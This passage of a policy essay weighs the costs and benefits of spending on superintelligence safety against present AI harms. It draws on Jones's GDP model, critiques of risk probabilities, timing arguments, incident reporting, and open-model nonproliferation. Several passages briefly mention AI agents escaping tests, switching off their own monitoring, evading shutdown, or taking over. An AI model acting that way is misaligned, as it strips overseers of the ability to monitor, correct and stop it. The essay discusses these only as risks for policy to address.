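| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65.1% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33.1%.

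The model runs that favour spending nothing combine a low risk with ineffective safety measures. Under Jones's main assumptions, the first dollar buys about $3 worth of safety. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the first dollar would buy about 60 cents' worth and would not be worth spending. The recommendation can fall from 5.9% of GDP to nothing when the removable share falls from a fifth to a tenth. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth, because Jones chose these values without reference to any actual measure.

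The sums are also far larger than anyone could spend sensibly at short notice. Even 1% of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, more than 800 times what Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research in total. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the paper for Stanford's business school, that he can't say exactly what the right number is. His model supports the claim that a good measure could justify a great deal of spending, but it doesn't show which measures are good.

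Jones's model compares spending on safety with ordinary consumption, such as a new car, but doesn't compare future harms with present ones. If a programme against AI-assisted fraud does more good than a new car, a safety project has to do more good than that programme to justify its funding.

Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that even at Yann LeCun's low estimates of the risk, a well-meaning planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. But that figure is for eliminating the danger completely. Their inference that people are spending far too little on safety research also requires evidence that the research would work.

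*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining its incentives to harm or help them. If helping would often suit it better, then even if misalignment were likely, catastrophe would be less likely.

### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this approach for AI. They know of two sound ways to estimate a probability. One is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, and the other is to calculate from a precise model, as a poker player does from the rules and the cards. Neither works for a catastrophe caused by AI, because there are no similar past events and no precise model. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

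Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, published by Grace and colleagues in 2024. The median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the mean was above 10%. A mean above the median suggests that some researchers gave very high figures. Individual estimates vary far more, from Ball's 0.01% to Tegmark's figure of over 90%, although the two men weren't answering quite the same question. In the illustrative example, with r at 1%, Ball's figure gives an expected gain of $100 million and Tegmark's gives $900 billion. A measure costing $1 billion would therefore be worth funding under Tegmark's estimate but not under Ball's.

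More precise arithmetic can't settle that disagreement, and a figure such as "15.8% of GDP" can make a guess look like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification" in the subtitle of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

The same essay, however, observes that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion. Nobody has counted past invasions or built a precise model of one, so governments rely on a rough judgement of probability. A government that spends nothing on superintelligence makes a similar judgement, whether or not it states a probability.

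For some decisions, a legislator needs only a rough estimate of p, enough to judge whether it is large enough for the measure to be worth its cost. In the illustrative example, with r at 1%, that threshold is 0.1%. Most of the surveyed researchers would probably accept that the danger is at least that large, so their disagreement about whether it is 5% or 50% wouldn't affect the decision. If the measure cost $70 billion, the threshold would rise to 7%, and the legislator would have to rely on the kind of figure that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

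They would instead choose policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false, and that people with very different values could accept. These standards help much more with screening out reckless measures than with dividing a budget. Two harmless policies can still compete for the same money, and somebody then has to judge which danger is more likely.

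### Tiny chances of vast losses

The calculation can also go wrong when L is enormous. As Loi and colleagues complained, a tiny chance of saving trillions of future people then counts for more than certain help for a million people today. This is Pascal's wager again, with a very large number in place of eternity. Supporters could defend any project by choosing a larger number, and work on present harms would never receive money.

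If the loss is infinite, any measure with the slightest chance of helping has an infinite expected value, so nobody can use expected value to rank a good measure above a poor one. Narayanan and Kapoor remark in passing that cost-benefit analysis with infinities tends to produce absurd conclusions.

Jones avoids much of this problem by leaving future generations out of his main calculation. At $10 million a life, the deaths of everyone in the United States would be a loss of about $3.4 quadrillion, which is vast but finite. He also starts from a risk of 1%, well within the range people normally insure against. The objection, though strong against someone who argues from a one-in-a-trillion chance, is therefore much weaker against someone who can defend a figure of 1%.

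A very small r is a problem even when p is substantial, because nobody can tell a measure with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction from one with the same chance of causing it. The two possibilities cancel out unless somebody can explain why one is more likely, as with the opposite outcomes that Hansson asks people to look for. A vast L is never a reason to choose a weak measure, because it also multiplies the value of every other measure against extinction, including better ones.

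A legislator could therefore ask sponsors to show that a measure is worthwhile even if they count only people now alive, and to describe the mechanism behind their value of r. A project that fails this standard depends entirely on a number nobody can check, though someone who cares a great deal about future generations will think the standard too strict.

### Acting now or leaving the problem to later AI

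Money spent today may be wasted if a later AI could do the same work for almost nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse still give reasons to start early on many problems besides misalignment. They consider the objection that we should prepare only for misalignment, because a misaligned superintelligence would make other preparations pointless and an aligned one could solve the remaining problems. They accept this for a few subjects, such as nanotechnology, where they would do little now beyond training some experts.

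A problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. For example, a politician or company head might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before a takeover by AI itself, because AI could more easily help people who want power and already have some than take power on its own. If those people succeeded, they would also control the superintelligence that was supposed to solve the problem.

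Sometimes the opportunity to deal with a problem closes before the problem arrives. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms may influence how many armed drones they build later. Governments may also reach major agreements about outer space by around 2027. These could last for decades, as the last significant space treaty has, almost unchanged, for nearly 60 years.

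Other solutions are slow no matter how clever the available AI is. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, officials need time to learn a new subject, and voters may have to wait years to replace a leader.

The last reason is that people bargain more fairly before they know who will win. The United States and China could each promise that if they reach superintelligence first, they will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having them all, because losing everything would be much worse than having a modest share. Once a country has won, it has no reason to make the promise. It may also have little reason to keep one it made earlier, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such commitments are very hard to make credible.

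Present harms easily meet the first of these conditions, because they are happening before any AI exists that could solve them. For example, a family that loses its benefits because of a software error needs help before a superintelligence could review the case.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, so they see no need to look as far ahead as MacAskill and Moorhouse do. They think people will be better able to prepare for what comes next after that change has happened. If they are right, much of today's detailed planning is for machines that nobody will build.

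The AI Futures Project replies that a distant danger can still deserve some work now. Its forecasters couldn't get a date for the next stage from Narayanan and Kapoor, so they guessed from the comparison with the Industrial Revolution that it might be 50 to 100 years away. They list problems that people wish earlier generations had tackled: climate change, the American national debt, antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and housing shortages in large cities. They argue that even on a slow timetable, superintelligence would be a problem for our children.

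These examples benefit from hindsight. Doctors knew decades ago that overusing antibiotics would breed resistant bacteria, and that the remedy was to prescribe fewer. Early work on superintelligence, by contrast, might address the wrong kind of machine. The AI Futures Project accepts that more distant dangers are harder to foresee and prevent, but it maintains that early work still has some value.

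Whether a measure is worth its cost can depend on how much its future benefits are reduced to account for delay and uncertainty. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion now and has an expected gain of $10 billion in 50 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that gain is worth about $2.3 billion today, which is still more than the cost. But if there is only a one-in-four chance that the work will still be relevant by then, the gain falls to less than $0.6 billion, which is below the cost. Training a few experts or agreeing on a reporting rule may still be worthwhile after these reductions, while detailed rules for a machine of unknown design probably won't be.

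Waiting is also much safer if people have agreed what will end the wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger, such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads 26% of the company's research. This is a slightly different measure, but it is a reason to doubt that such a trigger is 50 years away.

### Measures that serve both aims

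Some measures reduce both present harms and the danger from superintelligence, so a legislator doesn't have to choose between them. Other measures help with one and may make the other worse.

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on danger from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Making developers publish their tests and safety plans | Outsiders can look for bias and weak privacy | Outsiders can look for deception and poor shutdown controls |
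| Incident reporting | Regulators learn about fraud and wrongful decisions | Regulators learn about agents that escape from tests |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can reveal a discriminatory product | Staff can reveal a shutdown drill that the company skipped |
| Limiting who can obtain powerful AI | May concentrate power in a few companies | May make dangerous systems easier to monitor |
| Releasing open models | May increase competition and outside research | May spread systems that nobody can recall |

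The AI Futures Project supports the first three measures, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. Members of the two groups later wrote a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, although they still disagreed about whether AI would transform the world within a decade. Ball favors similar policies because he prefers measures that help in most futures.

A measure that isn't worth its cost as preparation alone can be worth it if it also reduces present harms. In the illustrative example, a $1 billion measure that removes 0.05% of the danger has an expected gain of only $0.5 billion. If the measure is a reporting system that also prevents $0.7 billion of fraud, the total gain is $1.2 billion, which exceeds the cost. Someone who thinks p is zero would still value the $0.7 billion and might support a cheaper version.

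Incident reporting would also improve the estimates. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, researchers know strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database collects cases from news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't find newsworthy. Whether a reporting law serves both aims depends on what companies must report. Regulators will learn nothing about discrimination if companies have to report only events that could have killed many people. But if companies must report every wrong answer from a chatbot, officials may overlook a report about an agent that switched off its own monitoring.

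Legislators are already working on transparency. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. It would set transparency requirements similar to those in California's SB 53 and give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. People who work on AI safety disagreed about whether that was enough.

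Some critics go further and argue that work on present problems makes separate work on superintelligence almost unnecessary. According to Swoboda and colleagues, these critics reason that AI threatens humanity only because of human frailty, so reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the threat. Since people have other good reasons to reduce them, the critics conclude that there is little need to spend much on superintelligence scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues regard this final step as open to debate.

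That step is weak even if the rest of the argument is true. Most house fires require someone to be careless, and people have many reasons to become more careful, but towns still pay for fire engines. General improvements might leave much of the danger in place, and a specific measure might remove more of it for less money. A legislator would have to compare the values of r for the two approaches.

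### Nonproliferation and open models

Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, through measures such as export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute advanced models, and bans on open-weight models. If superintelligence is possible and hard to control, a government would much rather monitor five companies than 5,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers should reject nonproliferation. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, criminals can ignore licences, and falling costs would force governments to use ever harsher methods. If only a few companies had advanced models, they would have more power over everyone else, and only their staff could study the models closely enough to do the best safety research. The theft of model weights would especially shock a society that had relied on keeping them secret.

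They add that a nonproliferation mindset can increase the danger it is meant to prevent. A developer that doesn't trust its users may leave safety decisions to the model and give it more information for making them, such as a user's search history. The model then has more independence and more access to private data, which is roughly what people who fear superintelligence want to avoid.

The AI Futures Project calls part of this argument a straw man. It doesn't want to ban open models while leaving company models alone, and it says hardly anyone in AI safety does. Most bills have included exceptions to protect open projects. Its forecasters expect company models to become dangerous long before open ones do, so they would regulate large companies first, or have the United States and China agree to slow down together. They think this would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk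 of misalignment, and might help open developers compete.

This reply removes much of the conflict for now but may only postpone the rest. If open models keep improving, they will eventually reach the level where the company models became dangerous. Somebody will then have to decide whether to allow their release.

Suppose a rule against releasing the most capable open models would remove 1% of the danger and do $20 billion of damage by weakening competition and reducing outside research. With L at $100 trillion, the rule's expected benefit exceeds that damage only if p is above 2%. Someone who puts p at 0.01% would reasonably oppose the rule, someone who puts it at 10% would reasonably support it, and a compromise might satisfy neither. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nonproliferation increases catastrophic risk, r is negative and the rule is not worth adopting at any value of p.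 The two sides could therefore make more progress by studying how open models affect r than by arguing about p.

One way to study that is to look at marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with company models, search engines and textbooks. If testers find that an open model gives an attacker almost nothing new, banning it has drawbacks and very little benefit. If the model would let anyone run agents that can evade a shutdown, the extra risk could be large, and no one could withdraw the model afterwards.

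Legislators could allow open releases until tests find an ability of that kind, then require a delay. If open models trail company models by a year, regulators would have about a year to study the ability and strengthen defences before an open model had it. They would have much less time if nobody began testing until the open model appeared.
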